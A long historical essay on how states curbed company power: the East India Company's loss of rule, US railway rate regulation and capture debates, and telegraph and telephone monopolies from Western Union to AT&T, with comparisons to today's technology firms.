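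In 1773 Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million (Srivastava gives £1.5 million) and passed the Regulating Act. The Act made Warren Hastings the first governor-general of Bengal and set up a supreme court in Calcutta, whose judges the Crown appointed. It also required the directors to show ministers their letters from India on revenue, war and government, which gave outsiders a regular right to inspect the company's affairs for the first time. Parliament had also resolved that the company's military and civil powers "of right belong to the State", and the directors replied that they would rather go without the loan than accept the terms. The prime minister, Lord North, decided not to press the point.

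In 1783 Charles James Fox, then a senior minister, tried to go much further. His bill, prepared with the politician and writer Edmund Burke, would have put the company under seven commissioners named by Parliament. The commissioners would also have controlled appointments in India, and Fox's opponents said that being able to hand out so many well-paid jobs would keep him and his friends in power for years. The Commons passed the bill, but George III then let it be known that he would regard any lord who voted for it as an enemy. The Lords rejected it, and the king dismissed the government.

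The next prime minister, William Pitt, passed a milder law in 1784. Pitt's India Act left the directors in charge of trade and most appointments, but put a Board of Control of six commissioners above them. The Board could read the company's dispatches on war, revenue and government, rewrite them, and make the directors send the new version. The Crown could recall the governor-general, the company's most senior official. Ministers could now overrule the company as well as inspect its papers, which gave them most of what Fox had wanted without control of the company's appointments.

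The Act also forbade the company to pursue "schemes of conquest", but it completely failed to prevent them. Gidney writes that the conquests in the years after Hastings were larger than Napoleon's in Europe. They took place under governors-general whom ministers had approved. Public control gave the British government a say in the company's wars, but the government wanted many of them.

Burke meanwhile pursued Hastings through impeachment, in which the Commons accuses an official and the Lords try him. The trial opened in 1788, and at first people paid as much as £50 for a ticket. Burke argued that Parliament had never delegated absolute power to anyone and could not do so. The Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795. The trial changed no law, but it publicised the company's conduct and established that its officials could be held to account in London. Hastings may also have been the wrong target.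 Dalrymple, in *The Anarchy*, judges him largely innocent of the charges.

Parliament removed the remaining powers mostly when the charter came up for renewal, every twenty years.

- **1793:** Parliament let private merchants send a limited quantity of goods on the company's ships, the first breach in its monopoly.
- **1813:** It opened the trade with India to other British merchants but left the company its monopoly of tea and of trade with China. The Act also declared that the company's territories were under the Crown's sovereignty, which settled the argument North had avoided.
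- **1833:** It ended the company's trade altogether. The company went on governing India on the Crown's behalf, and its shareholders received a fixed dividend of 10.5% a year out of Indian taxes.

By 1833 the East India Company no longer traded. In 1857 Indian soldiers in its army began a rebellion that spread across northern India, and the fighting and reprisals killed hundreds of thousands of people. Parliament abolished company rule in 1858. The company's army passed to the Crown, and a minister in London, the secretary of state for India, took over from the directors. This was an early *nationalisation*, the transfer of a private company or its functions to state ownership. The company did little more than pay dividends until 1874, when the government bought out the shareholders and dissolved it.

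### The company's friends in Parliament

Company rule ended 85 years after the Regulating Act, a delay Dalrymple blames on the company's influence over the politicians who were supposed to control it. A parliamentary inquiry in 1695 found that the company had bribed politicians, partly with its own shares. It later supported friendly candidates for election. Dalrymple writes that around 40% of members of Parliament (MPs) owned its shares at the time of the 1773 loan, that more than a fifth of its directors sat in Parliament at some point, and that about one MP in twenty sat on its board.

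The figure for board members cannot be right for any single year. The House of Commons had 558 members, so one in twenty would be about 28, but the company had only 24 directors. The figure may include everyone who held both positions over a long period. The 40% figure is possible, but share ownership could influence an MP in more than one direction. A shareholder in 1773 wanted Parliament to rescue the company, and might also have welcomed some supervision of the managers who had nearly bankrupted it.

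*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to favour the interests of the firms it oversees. There are signs of it here: North gave up the claim to Bengal after the company had used its connections, Parliament cleared Clive in the same year, and Burke expected the company's friends and money to secure Hastings's acquittal. But a House with many shareholders among its members also passed the Regulating Act, and eleven years later Parliament placed the company under the Board of Control. The company's influence delayed and softened the laws but did not prevent them.

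### What other companies received for their powers

Other company-states ended in bankruptcy, negotiation or a forced sale.

| Company | End of its rule | How it ended | What the state paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch East India Company | 1796–99 | The Dutch state took over a bankrupt company | No purchase price, but the state assumed debts of more than 100 million guilders |
| English East India Company | 1858 | Parliament abolished its rule after a rebellion | Dividends until 1874, then £200 for each £100 of stock, about £12 million in all |
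| Hudson's Bay Company | 1869–70 | It surrendered its territory by agreement | £300,000 from Canada, and a twentieth of the fertile prairie land |
| Royal Niger Company | 1900 | The British government revoked its charter | £865,000, and half of certain mining royalties for 99 years |
| British South Africa Company | 1923–24 | White settlers and the British government took over its territories | £3.75 million, and the company kept its mineral rights |

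The Hudson's Bay Company gave up its rights of government in a deed of November 1869 but stayed in business, in later years as a chain of department stores, until it collapsed in 2025. The Métis, people of mixed Indigenous and European descent living in the Red River settlement, learned that the company had agreed to transfer their home without consulting them. They set up their own government and forced Canada to negotiate, which delayed the transfer by several months.

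The two African companies belonged to a revival of the chartered company in the 1880s, when Britain again wanted territory without paying to govern it. The Royal Niger Company held what is now part of Nigeria, but it could not keep French troops out of land it claimed, so the British government had to raise its own force. The British South Africa Company, founded by the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes, ruled what are now Zimbabwe and Zambia for more than thirty years without paying its shareholders a dividend. Phillips and Sharman class it among the loss-making failures.

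When a company was solvent, the state generally compensated its shareholders for losing powers that a state had given them largely for free. The people under company rule received no compensation. Indians were even worse off, because their taxes paid the shareholders' dividends.

### Why did the companies lose?

Misrule only partly explains why chartered companies lost their powers, though it is the most familiar explanation. It fits the dates in India, where the first serious law followed a famine and the last followed a rebellion. But Parliament had done little about misrule in Bengal for years before 1773, even though it was obvious. Governments also took power from companies that had caused no comparable scandal, such as the Hudson's Bay Company.

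Insolvency explains more of how the companies lost their powers. Phillips and Sharman argue that company-states could make money from ports and shipping but not from ruling large populations, because armies and officials cost more than conquered land brought in. Both Dutch companies failed in this way. The English company's request for a loan gave Parliament its first real chance to impose conditions. But insolvency cannot explain every later step, since in 1813 and 1833 the state took away the company's trade, the part of its business that was supposed to make a profit.

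Srivastava's explanation, that states came to see the companies as rival sovereigns, helps account for how British politicians argued in the 1770s and 1780s, but it applies poorly elsewhere. The Dutch company had made its treaties in the name of the States General from the beginning, and the Hudson's Bay charter reserved sovereignty to the king.

The most general explanation is that states became stronger. During the nineteenth century, European governments built up salaried civil services, chose officials by examination, suppressed piracy and learned to move armies across oceans. They no longer needed companies for this work, and merchants no longer needed private navies. This explains why so many company-states disappeared within about a century and why the revivals in Africa were short-lived.

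Stronger states probably made the takeovers possible, and insolvency, revolt or foreign competition determined when each one happened. In 1773 the British government could not have governed Bengal directly. By 1858 it had supervised the company's government of India for 74 years and had officials who knew how to run the country.

### The East India Company and technology firms

Dalrymple compared technology firms with the East India Company in a *New York Times* essay in August 2026, which is also available from DT Next as *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*. He argues that the largest technology firms have begun to acquire the attributes of states, and that some are now about as powerful as the Company was at its height. He relies partly on market values, but his other arguments are stronger.

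One similarity is that both kinds of company control routes that others have to use. The Dutch company carried about 72% of the seaborne trade around the Cape of Good Hope in the 1710s, and the English company carried about three-quarters of the tonnage between Europe and Asia in the 1820s. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, launched around three-quarters of what the world put into orbit in 2025. Dalrymple also points to military work. SpaceX's satellite network Starlink carried much of Ukraine's battlefield communication after the Russian invasion, and Musk's decisions about where it would operate affected the fighting.

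Dalrymple also warns about companies' influence over their own governments. The biggest technology firms spent $36 million on lobbying the American federal government in the first half of 2025 and employed about one lobbyist for every two members of Congress. Once a company is large enough, he argues, its solvency becomes the state's concern. To help the East India Company repay its loan, Parliament let it sell surplus tea directly in America in 1773. Colonists threw the tea into Boston harbour, and within three years they had declared independence. Dalrymple says the law cost Britain its colonies, but this leaves out a decade of earlier quarrels over taxation. He concludes that states can control corporations if they are willing to confront them, but that delay makes this much harder.

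The popular claim that the company once controlled half of the world's trade is almost certainly false, and Dalrymple's trade figures are more careful. Srivastava puts England's share of Asian trade at a third in 1780 and two-thirds in 1820. With about a third of the trade on one route in 1780, the company could not have had half of world trade, which also included Atlantic sugar, Baltic grain and everything that European and Asian countries sold to their neighbours. Asian goods were only about a seventh of England's imports in the early 1770s. The two-thirds share in 1820 included other firms' business, because the company no longer had a monopoly of British trade with India. The claim was probably first made about trade between Europe and Asia, and people dropped that limit as they repeated it.

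Parts of Dalrymple's history also exaggerate how free the company was. He says its charter authorised it to wage war from the start, which is doubtful, and that it answered only to its shareholders. The Regulating Act was already fifteen years old, and the Board of Control had been rewriting the company's dispatches for more than three years, by the impeachment of 1788, which he presents as the moment when the state finally acted. The long delay he describes, until 1858, was mostly a delay in abolishing a company that ministers already supervised.

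Other differences between the East India Company and technology firms are larger. Dalrymple concedes the most important one: today's firms have no standing armies and have conquered no territory. After 1765, the company's main income came from taxes that it could collect by force. A technology firm may be very hard to leave, but it cannot send soldiers after customers who do. Starlink gives its owner real influence over a war that others are fighting, but not the ability to start and fight one.

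An exchange of letters between London and Calcutta took about ten months, so the East India Company's officials could begin and end a war before the directors heard of it. A modern government can contact a technology firm's head office within the hour, and the firm's managers usually live under that government's laws. Many users in the firm's home country can also vote for the politicians who regulate it, which Bengalis under the company could not do. Users abroad are in a weaker position, closer to that of the company's Indian subjects.

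Other differences make technology firms harder to control than the East India Company was. The company needed Parliament to renew its charter, and Parliament could demand something each time. An ordinary modern corporation has no expiry date, though a government could still issue it a licence that expires. In 1858 the British state took over the company's army and tax offices and kept them running with much the same staff. It is less clear that a government could do this with a firm whose value lies in research and in engineers who are free to resign.

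The word "tamed" also overstates how much the takeover of 1858 helped the people under company rule. The takeover made India's rulers accountable to Parliament, where Indians had no vote, and Dalrymple himself writes that Britain's economic exploitation of the country continued much as before.

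## How were the railways brought under public control?

The American railways of the late nineteenth century resembled today's technology firms more closely than the East India Company did. They were ordinary corporations under the laws of their own country, and many of the people they overcharged could vote. Even so, Congress did not give a public agency real power over their prices until 1906, which was 35 years after Illinois passed a law against unfair rates.

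### Land, police and clocks

Between 1850 and 1871 the federal government granted about 130 million acres of public land, nearly the area of France, to support railway building. Companies that built ahead of settlement could decide where towns would stand and sell the plots around the stations. Some also had their own police. A Pennsylvania law of 1865 let railways nominate and pay officers, but the governor commissioned them and gave them powers of arrest. In Weber's terms, the railways still used force with the state's permission.

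Railway companies even changed how Americans kept time. Until 1883 most towns kept their own time by the sun, and the railways used about fifty different times. On 18 November 1883 the companies switched to a few standard zones, and most towns reset their clocks to match. Congress did not make the zones law until 1918.

Railway companies had close ties to politicians. The libertarian Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era* reports that 28 of 53 railway presidents in the 1870s held political jobs before or during their presidency, and that 14 took such jobs afterwards. This does not prove that they bent the law. More direct evidence is that members of Congress bought cheap shares in Crédit Mobilier, the construction company behind the Union Pacific line, in the late 1860s, and that railways gave legislators and judges free passes.

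### How a rate could ruin a town or a firm

Most people felt a railway's power through its prices. Large cities usually had several competing lines, but many small towns had only one. According to a teaching note from Oxford University Press, rate wars could push long-haul prices below the cost of running the lines, and railways made up the loss with short-haul business.

According to the record in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway Company v. Illinois* (1886), the Wabash railway charged one firm $39 to carry 26,000 pounds of freight from Peoria, Illinois, to New York, and another firm $65 for the same weight from Gilman, which was 86 miles nearer to New York on the same route. If the load was all corn, at 56 pounds to the bushel, the extra $26 came to about 5.6 cents a bushel. Farmers sold corn for roughly 35 cents a bushel in those years. New York buyers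 had no reason to pay more for corn from Gilman, so a Gilman dealer had to offer farmers about a sixth less.

Railways could also favour one firm over another with a rebate, a secret refund of part of the published rate. Suppose two refiners each spend $3.00 to make a barrel of oil and $1.50 to ship it to a port, where it sells for $4.60. Each makes 10 cents. The railway refunds 50 cents a barrel to the larger refiner in return for regular trainloads. That refiner can cut its price to $4.30 and still make 30 cents, while its rival, unaware of the refund, loses 20 cents on every barrel it sells at that price.

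In 1872 the main railways serving the Pennsylvania oilfields agreed to a scheme like this with a group of refiners that included John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil. The railways also promised the group a "drawback", a payment on oil that its competitors shipped. Protests by oil producers ended the scheme within weeks, but by then Rockefeller had bought most of the other refineries in Cleveland.

### The Granger laws and *Munn v. Illinois*

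Farmers organised first. The Grange, a farmers' association founded in 1867, gave its name to the "Granger laws", which capped railway and warehouse charges or banned unequal ones in several Midwestern states. The leading test case concerned Chicago's grain elevators, the warehouses that moved grain from trains to ships. Grain from seven or eight states passed through fourteen elevators, controlled by nine firms that agreed their prices each year. An Illinois law of 1871 required elevator operators to hold a licence and capped storage charges at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days. Two operators, Munn and Scott, ignored both rules, and a court fined them $100.

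They argued that the cap took their property without due process of law. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument seven to two. Chief Justice Morrison Waite relied on Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, who had written that property "affected with a public interest" is no longer purely private. Hale's example was a wharf. Its owner could normally charge whatever customers would agree to, but if it was the only wharf in a port, the charges had to be reasonable because everybody had to use it.

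Waite placed railways in the same tradition, as *common carriers*, businesses bound by law to serve all comers on equal and reasonable terms. English law had provided for limits on carriers' prices since the early 1690s. Waite wrote that carriers exercise "a sort of public office". The duty came from what the business did, so it applied even to firms that had never received a charter or a monopoly from the state.

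Justice Stephen Field dissented because he thought this reasoning would destroy the rights of private property. His worry was reasonable, since Waite's list of businesses that governments had regulated included bakers and chimney sweeps, and Waite told owners who feared abuse by legislatures to seek protection at the polls, not in the courts. But Waite also emphasised that the elevators might be a "virtual monopoly", which suggests a narrower test. The Court later narrowed the legislatures' power, and from 1898 it required them to leave companies a fair return on their property.

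The Court applied *Munn* to railways in other cases, but the state laws worked badly. The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* calls the state regulations and commissions "ineffective, incompetent, and even corrupt". In the Wabash case of 1886, the Court held that a state could not regulate any part of a journey that crossed its border, so Illinois could protect a farmer who shipped corn to Chicago but not one who shipped it to New York.

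### A commission without power over rates

The Wabash ruling ended a deadlock in Congress. In *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987) describe a decade of stalemate between the House, where short-haul shippers dominated, and the Senate, where railways did. The two chambers agreed on a compromise within six weeks of the ruling. The Interstate Commerce Act became law in February 1887 and made several changes:

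- Rates had to be "reasonable and just", and railways could not give rebates or undue preference to any person, firm or town.
- A railway could not charge more for a shorter trip than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction, if conditions were "substantially similar".
- Railways could not pool their traffic or earnings, as their cartels had done.
- They had to post their rates in every station, stick to them, and give ten days' notice of an increase.
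- A new Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) of five members could summon witnesses and demand a railway's books. No member could own railway shares.

The Act's ban on pooling encouraged price competition, but its ban on charging less for a long haul than a short one discouraged it. The Act also did not specify whether the commission could set rates.

The Interstate Commerce Commission assumed that it could set railway rates. In 1894 it ordered railways to lower their charges from Cincinnati and Chicago to a group of southern towns. It capped the rate for the most expensive class of freight from Cincinnati to Atlanta, for instance, at 86 cents per hundred pounds. The railways did not comply. The commission's lawyers warned that an order merely to be reasonable would amount to "a moral lecture", but in May 1897 the Supreme Court ruled in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans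 and Texas Pacific Railway Company* that Congress had given the commission no power to prescribe rates. The commission could condemn an existing rate but not set a new one, so a railway could respond with a trivial cut and wait for the next complaint.

The other defeat came that November in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Alabama Midland Ry Co*. Merchants in Troy, Alabama, complained that railways favoured Montgomery, a larger town farther along the line. The Court held that the rule on short hauls did not apply if competition at Montgomery made conditions there different. Competition was the usual reason for cheap long hauls, so the rule now had little effect. Justice John Marshall Harlan protested that the Court had left the commission unable to do anything effective. In an encyclopedia entry on the two cases, David Gordon counts one successful appeal by the commission to the Supreme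 Court between 1897 and 1906.

The railways did have an argument for unequal rates. In *East Tennessee, Virginia and Georgia Railway Company v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1901), the commission itself had found that the railways had to charge less to Nashville than to Chattanooga, which was nearer, or give up the Nashville traffic. Track costs about the same however many trains use it, so if the Nashville traffic earned more than the cost of carrying it, losing it would have left Chattanooga's shippers to pay for more of the track.

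### The Hepburn Act

Congress acted against rebates again in 1903 with the Elkins Act, which punished any departure from the published rate. According to the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *Railroad Regulation*, major railways supported it, partly because they preferred open prices to secret rebates for a few powerful firms. Around the same time, railways raised their rates to cover rising costs, and according to the Theodore Roosevelt Center's *The Hepburn Act*, this angered passengers and shippers. President Roosevelt pressed for a stronger law, and in 1906 Congress passed the Hepburn Act, formally titled *An Act to amend an Act entitled "An Act to regulate commerce"*.

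From 1906, after a complaint and a hearing, the commission could set a maximum rate for up to two years. Its order took effect unless the commission or a court suspended it. Previously a railway could ignore an order until the commission won in court, but now the railway had to sue to block it. The penalty for disobeying was $5,000 per offence, and each day counted as a separate offence.

The commission could also prescribe the form of every account a railway kept. Railways could not lawfully keep any other accounts, and the commission's examiners could inspect a railway's books at any time. Congress banned most free passes too. The long list of people who could still travel free included ministers of religion, newsboys and railway staff, but not legislators or judges.

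The Act's *commodities clause* barred railways from carrying across state lines any goods they had produced or had an interest in, except timber and whatever they needed for their own operations. It was an early form of *structural separation*, a rule that the owner of a network may not also compete with the businesses that depend on it. vLex's *Hepburn Act 34 Stat. 584 (1906)* explains that Congress aimed the clause mainly at railways serving mining interests. A railway that owned a coal mine could deny wagons to a rival mine or charge it a ruinous rate. A ban on unequal treatment would help the rival only if someone could prove the mistreatment, whereas separation removes the railway's motive for it.

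In 1909 the Supreme Court weakened the clause by holding that a railway could still carry the coal of a company in which it merely owned shares. Later rulings denied this exception to railways that ran the coal company as one of their own departments. In 1910 Congress repaired the short-haul rule, let the commission suspend rate increases, and extended its authority to telegraph and telephone companies.

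### Breaking companies up

The government also used antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 banned combinations in restraint of trade, and in 1904 the Supreme Court ruled five to four under the act against Northern Securities, a holding company through which the banker J. P. Morgan and the railway owner James J. Hill had combined two competing lines to the Pacific Northwest. The ruling showed that the government could undo a merger by the country's most powerful financiers. But it did not help towns served by only one line, and the two railways merged in 1970.

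In 1911 the Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil, whose share of American oil refining had already fallen from about nine-tenths at its peak to about two-thirds. The company split into 34, and its shareholders received shares in each, so the same people owned the supposed competitors. Rockefeller became richer as the shares rose. The successors at first mostly kept to their old territories, and real competition among them took years to develop.

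### Who gained from regulation?

Until the 1960s, most historians thought that farmers and other shippers had won railway regulation against bitter resistance from the railways, according to Harbeson's (1967) review of *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* by the historian Gabriel Kolko. Kolko argued that the railways had wanted regulation. Their private cartels kept collapsing because members secretly cut prices, and a federal agency might hold prices up for them.

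The railways' support for the Elkins Act fits Kolko's theory, but the 1887 Act banned the pools that had held the cartels together, and railways then spent years fighting the commission in court. Some of their apparent support for regulation was probably a concession. According to an Econlib essay, the Union Pacific's president, Charles Francis Adams Jr., recommended a commission in 1885 that would do little more than publicise abuses, at a time when he had reason to fear stricter regulation. The historian Maury Klein, quoted on the free-market blog MasterResource, concluded that Kolko's version of the thesis had been "pretty thoroughly demolished".

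In *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) made a more general case for regulatory capture, though he did not use that phrase. He wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". A rule that costs each voter a few dollars may be worth millions to one industry, so the industry will pay for lobbyists and campaigns while most voters never hear of the rule. Above all, he expected industries to seek barriers against new competitors. For example, by 1971 the ICC also licensed trucking firms, and their number had fallen steadily even though the freight they carried had grown immensely and more than 5,000 applications for licences arrived each year.

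Stigler also studied state weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take short-haul business from railways. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railways relied on long hauls that trucks could not yet match, and where roads were better. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Road safety does not easily explain that difference. The statistical evidence is weaker, since a government that cared only about its roads would also allow heavier trucks on better ones. An assessment in ProMarket, which the University of Chicago's Stigler Center publishes, says that Stigler overclaimed from crude evidence, but that business influence on regulation is real and important.

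Gilligan and colleagues doubt that either side in this debate had identified the right winners. They argue that the short-haul rule could benefit both small-town shippers and railways, at the expense of city shippers. Suppose a railway carries 100 loads from a captive town at $65 each and 100 from a competitive city at $39, for a total of $10,400. The Act makes it charge both the same, and it chooses $55, so the town's shippers pay $10 less per load and the city's pay $16 more. If it now carries 105 loads from the town and 90 from the city, it earns $10,725. Before the Act, rivals would have undercut the $55 price in the city. Now they are less willing to, because they would have to cut prices in their own captive towns as well.

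To test this, they used monthly share prices from 1884 to 1888. They measured how much more shares rose than general market conditions would predict in the two months around the Wabash ruling and the two months when the new commission began to interpret the Act. Coal companies, which shipped over short distances, gained 15.8% across both periods. The five groups of railways gained between 2.3% and 13.1%. Railways with high returns on their capital, a sign of captive towns, gained most. Railways whose cartels had often broken down did not gain more than others, although Kolko's theory predicts that they would.

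The study shows what investors expected, not what happened later, and other news in those four months could have moved the shares. Some coal companies also had close ties to railways, so they are an imperfect stand-in for small shippers. Still, other research also shows that short-haul rates fell and long-haul rates rose after 1887, which suggests that neither side simply won.

Capture seems to describe the later ICC better than the early one. Congress gave it the power to set minimum rates in 1920 and authority over trucking in 1935, so it could protect carriers from competition. This regulation eventually hurt the railways too, because the commission was slow to let them change prices or close unprofitable lines while trucks took their traffic. Scribner (2013), in *Slow Train Coming*, a paper from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues that a century of severe regulation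 had nearly ruined the industry by the time the Staggers Act of 1980 freed most of its prices. Over the next two decades, average rates fell by roughly half after inflation. Deregulation was not the only cause, and by 1980 many shippers could use trucks instead, whereas few farmers in Gilman had an alternative to the railway in 1886. Congress abolished the ICC in 1995 and gave its remaining duties to a smaller board.

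Railway deregulation is only weak evidence against Stigler, because most railways wanted it. Trucking is a better counterexample, because Congress opened that industry to new competitors in the same year even though the established trucking firms and their main union opposed it.

### State ownership in Prussia

Prussia, the largest German state, bought its railways instead. In 1876 Otto von Bismarck tried and failed to bring all German lines under the imperial government. In 1879 Prussia began exchanging private shareholders' stock for state bonds, and by the mid-1880s it owned most of the main lines. The purchase took less than a decade, while the United States took nineteen years to give its railway commission the power to cap prices.

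State ownership removed private owners' power to favour a firm or town, but it did not make rates equal. The Prussian state railways charged special low rates to support exports and particular industries, though they published these rates and consulted councils of shippers. Shippers with complaints now had to take them to a government that profited from the rates. Railway profits became one of the state's largest sources of income, which made the government less dependent on taxes that parliament had to approve.

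### What each step needed

The American measures depended on one another, which partly explains why they took so long. A rebate is a discount from an official price, so nobody could prove one until railways had to publish their rates in 1887. Even then, a shipper who suspected a rival's rebate needed someone who could read the railway's books. Uniform accounts, which made companies' costs comparable, came only in 1906. Without them, the commission had little basis for deciding what rate was reasonable.

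The commission also needed more staff, and grew from fewer than 200 people in 1905 to more than 500 in 1909. Because the courts demanded a fair return for the railways, someone had to determine what each railway's property was worth. Congress ordered a valuation of the whole network in 1913, and the commission was still working on it in the 1920s.

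## How have societies governed private control of communication networks?

From the late 1860s, the American newspapers that printed complaints about the railways got most of their national news through one telegraph company. That company had a strong interest in what they printed about telegraphs.

The US government had an early chance to own the telegraph network. According to the American Historical Association's *Historical Perspectives on Federal Regulation of the Media* (2024), Samuel Morse tried to sell his telegraph patent to Congress in 1844. The Post Office ran the first line for a while, and in 1846 the postmaster general warned Congress that it was unsafe to leave such an instrument "in the hands of private individuals uncontrolled by law" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast). Congress declined to pay for more lines, and private firms built the rest.

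### Western Union and the Associated Press

By 1866 Western Union had absorbed its last two national competitors. Nonnenmacher's *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry* puts its market share at over 90%. The same year, Congress passed a Telegraph Act that encouraged new competitors by letting any telegraph company run wires along post roads. The act also gave the government an option, never used, to buy the lines after five years. Wolff's *The Telegraph Act of 1866* acknowledges that the law had limited aims but considers the debate behind it a bold response to a monopoly larger than any the country had seen.

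The Associated Press (AP) was an alliance of newspaper associations that gathered news and telegraphed it to their members. According to Lasar (2011), its two main branches got privileged use of Western Union's wires in 1867 in exchange for a promise never to "encourage or support any opposition or competing Telegraph Company". Member newspapers agreed to take news only from the AP, and a new paper could join only with the support of existing members in its region.

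These contracts protected both monopolies. A new paper needed telegraphic news, but its local rivals could keep it out of the AP. A new news agency had to pay higher telegraph rates than Western Union charged the AP. A new telegraph company needed large customers, but the newspapers had promised not to help it. A competitor therefore had to enter at least two of these businesses at once. Lasar writes that when the economist Henry George tried to run his own news service from Philadelphia for a San Francisco paper, Western Union cut him off and the venture collapsed.

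The arrangement also affected the debate over whether to regulate it. A newspaper that criticised the AP risked losing its membership. A Senate investigation concluded in 1874 that Western Union had bound the AP to oppose rival telegraph companies, and had then cited the newspapers' columns as evidence that the public wanted no change. The public was poorly placed to notice this because, according to Blondheim's *Rehearsal for Media Regulation* (2004), almost everyone who read a newspaper saw AP reports daily, but few had heard of the AP.

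Western Union's president told a House hearing that "the mere fact of monopoly proves nothing", and some evidence supported him. Nonnenmacher reports that the average price of a message fell from $1.09 in 1867 to 30 cents in 1900, while annual traffic grew from 5.8 million messages to 63.2 million. But prices in general also fell during these decades, and Western Union still kept 30 to 40 percent of its revenue as profit.

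State laws achieved little because most telegrams crossed state borders. *Three monopolies that built the telegraph*, from Revolutions in Communication, counts 96 bills and resolutions and 48 committee reports in Congress on the two monopolies between 1870 and 1910. Western Union's lobbyists blocked nearly all of the legislation, and the company gave politicians free telegrams, much as the railways gave them free passes.

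### Telegrams and news in the election of 1876

The best-known accusation against the two companies concerns the presidential election of 1876. The Democrat, Samuel Tilden, won the popular vote, but both parties claimed the electoral votes of Florida, Louisiana and South Carolina. A commission awarded every disputed vote to the Republican, Rutherford Hayes, who won by 185 electoral votes to 184.

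An article from the History News Network accuses Western Union of helping Hayes on election night by leaking a telegram to the *New York Times*, a Republican paper, to stop him from conceding. But Hoogenboom writes in *Disputed Election* that the paper refused to call the election for Tilden because of encouraging reports from the disputed states and a hint of doubt among Democrats. Lasar says that nervous Democrats contacted the *Times* themselves to ask for news, in which case its editor did not need a leak.

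Lasar makes the more serious claim that, during the months of dispute, Western Union passed Democrats' telegrams to William Henry Smith, a senior AP manager and friend of Hayes, who used them to advise Hayes's camp. Lasar presents this as fact but cites no document.

The best-documented leak came instead from telegrams that Congress had obtained. According to Haworth's *Disputed Election of 1876* (1906), Congress ordered Western Union in January 1877 to hand over the politicians' telegrams, more than 30,000 in all. The company later got them back and burned them, except for about 750 that had stayed with a Senate committee's messenger. Some of these reached the Republican *New York Tribune*, whose staff broke the Democrats' ciphers and published the messages in October 1878. They showed Democratic agents negotiating to buy Florida's vote and, for $80,000, South Carolina's. Tilden's nephew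 had approved some of the offers, but no deal went through, and Tilden denied knowing of them in time. Democrats alleged that Western Union's president had let Republicans remove their own incriminating messages first, but nobody could prove that such messages had existed.

The evidence of slanted news is stronger. *News Over the Wires*, a summary of Blondheim's book, describes the AP's coverage as extremely biased towards Hayes, and angry Democrats renamed it the "Hayessociated Press". But nobody has measured whether the coverage changed any votes. Coverage after polling day could influence only how politicians and the public behaved while officials settled the result.

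The affair also exposed a gap in the law. Congress had banned the surveillance of letters in 1792, and in 1878 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected sealed mail from searches without a warrant. Neither rule covered telegrams. Users had only Western Union's promise of secrecy, which did not protect them once Congress demanded the files.

### Britain buys its telegraphs

Britain's Parliament authorised the purchase of the country's private telegraph companies in 1868, and the Post Office took over the lines in 1870. Newspapers had campaigned for the purchase, partly because the companies also supplied them with news and charged heavily for it. Provincial papers set up their own agency, the Press Association, and the Post Office carried its reports at a reduced rate. Nationalisation therefore separated ownership of the telegraph lines from the supply of news, which the United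 States had failed to do.

Frank Scudamore, the Post Office official behind the scheme, badly underestimated its cost. In Hansard's *Post Office the Postal Telegraph*, the MP Julian Goldsmid reviews the figures a few years later. Scudamore first estimated £2.4 million, then raised this to a maximum of £6 million before Parliament voted. Spending had since passed £9.5 million, and many railway companies were still waiting for payment. Scudamore had planned for 1,528 clerks but employed 4,913 within six months of the takeover. He also paid for new lines with money from the Post Office's savings bank without Parliament's approval, and the Commons formally expressed regret in 1873.

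Goldsmid was attacking the scheme, but his figures also show what users gained. Telegrams rose from about 7.5 million a year before the purchase to 19 million in the mid-1870s, at a uniform price of a shilling for twenty words. Traffic had already grown about a hundredfold under private ownership between 1850 and 1868. In the year to March 1875 the service took in about £45,000 more than it spent, but interest on the £9.5 million debt, at the 3.5% the government had assumed, came to about £330,000 a year. Taxpayers were therefore subsidising each telegram by roughly fourpence.

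The losses continued into the next century. Hochfelder's *A Comparison of the Postal Telegraph Movement* (2000) concludes that the service was cheap and accessible but ran a large deficit and held back the telephone. The Post Office had a reason to hold back the telephone, which competed with its telegrams. In 1880 it won a ruling that a telephone was legally a telegraph, and it then charged private telephone companies a tenth of their revenue for a licence. Public ownership had removed the private monopolist, but it gave the state a similar interest in protecting an old network from a new one.

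### AT&T, from 1910 to the break-up

In the United States, the telephone developed separately from the telegraph. An 1879 contract, examined in *Constructing an Industrial Divide* (Hochfelder, 2011), gave the telephone market to the Bell company and left the telegraph to Western Union. When Bell's main patents expired in the 1890s, thousands of independent companies appeared, and by 1907 they ran about half of the country's telephones. Bell's parent company, American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), generally refused to connect them to its long-distance lines, so many businesses had to rent two telephones to reach all their customers. In 1909, AT&T bought control of Western Union.

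Over the next 75 years the government extracted four main concessions from AT&T.

| Measure | What AT&T gave up | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mann-Elkins Act, 1910 | The freedom to set unreasonable or unequal interstate charges | Its whole business |
| Kingsbury Commitment, 1913 | Western Union, exclusive use of its long-distance lines, and the purchase of competing telephone companies without approval | Its local and long-distance networks, and its equipment factories |
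| Consent decree, 1956 | Royalties on its existing patents, and the right to enter most unregulated businesses | Western Electric, its equipment maker |
| Break-up, 1984 | Its 22 local telephone companies | Long-distance service, Western Electric and most of its research laboratories |

The 1910 law made telegraph and telephone companies common carriers, but the Interstate Commerce Commission was busy with railways and seldom used its new power over these companies.

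The Kingsbury Commitment was a letter to the attorney general from Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice-president. The government had recently broken up Standard Oil, and AT&T wanted to avoid being broken up too. The American Historical Association describes the commitment as a negotiated consent decree, but Nonnenmacher calls it unilateral.

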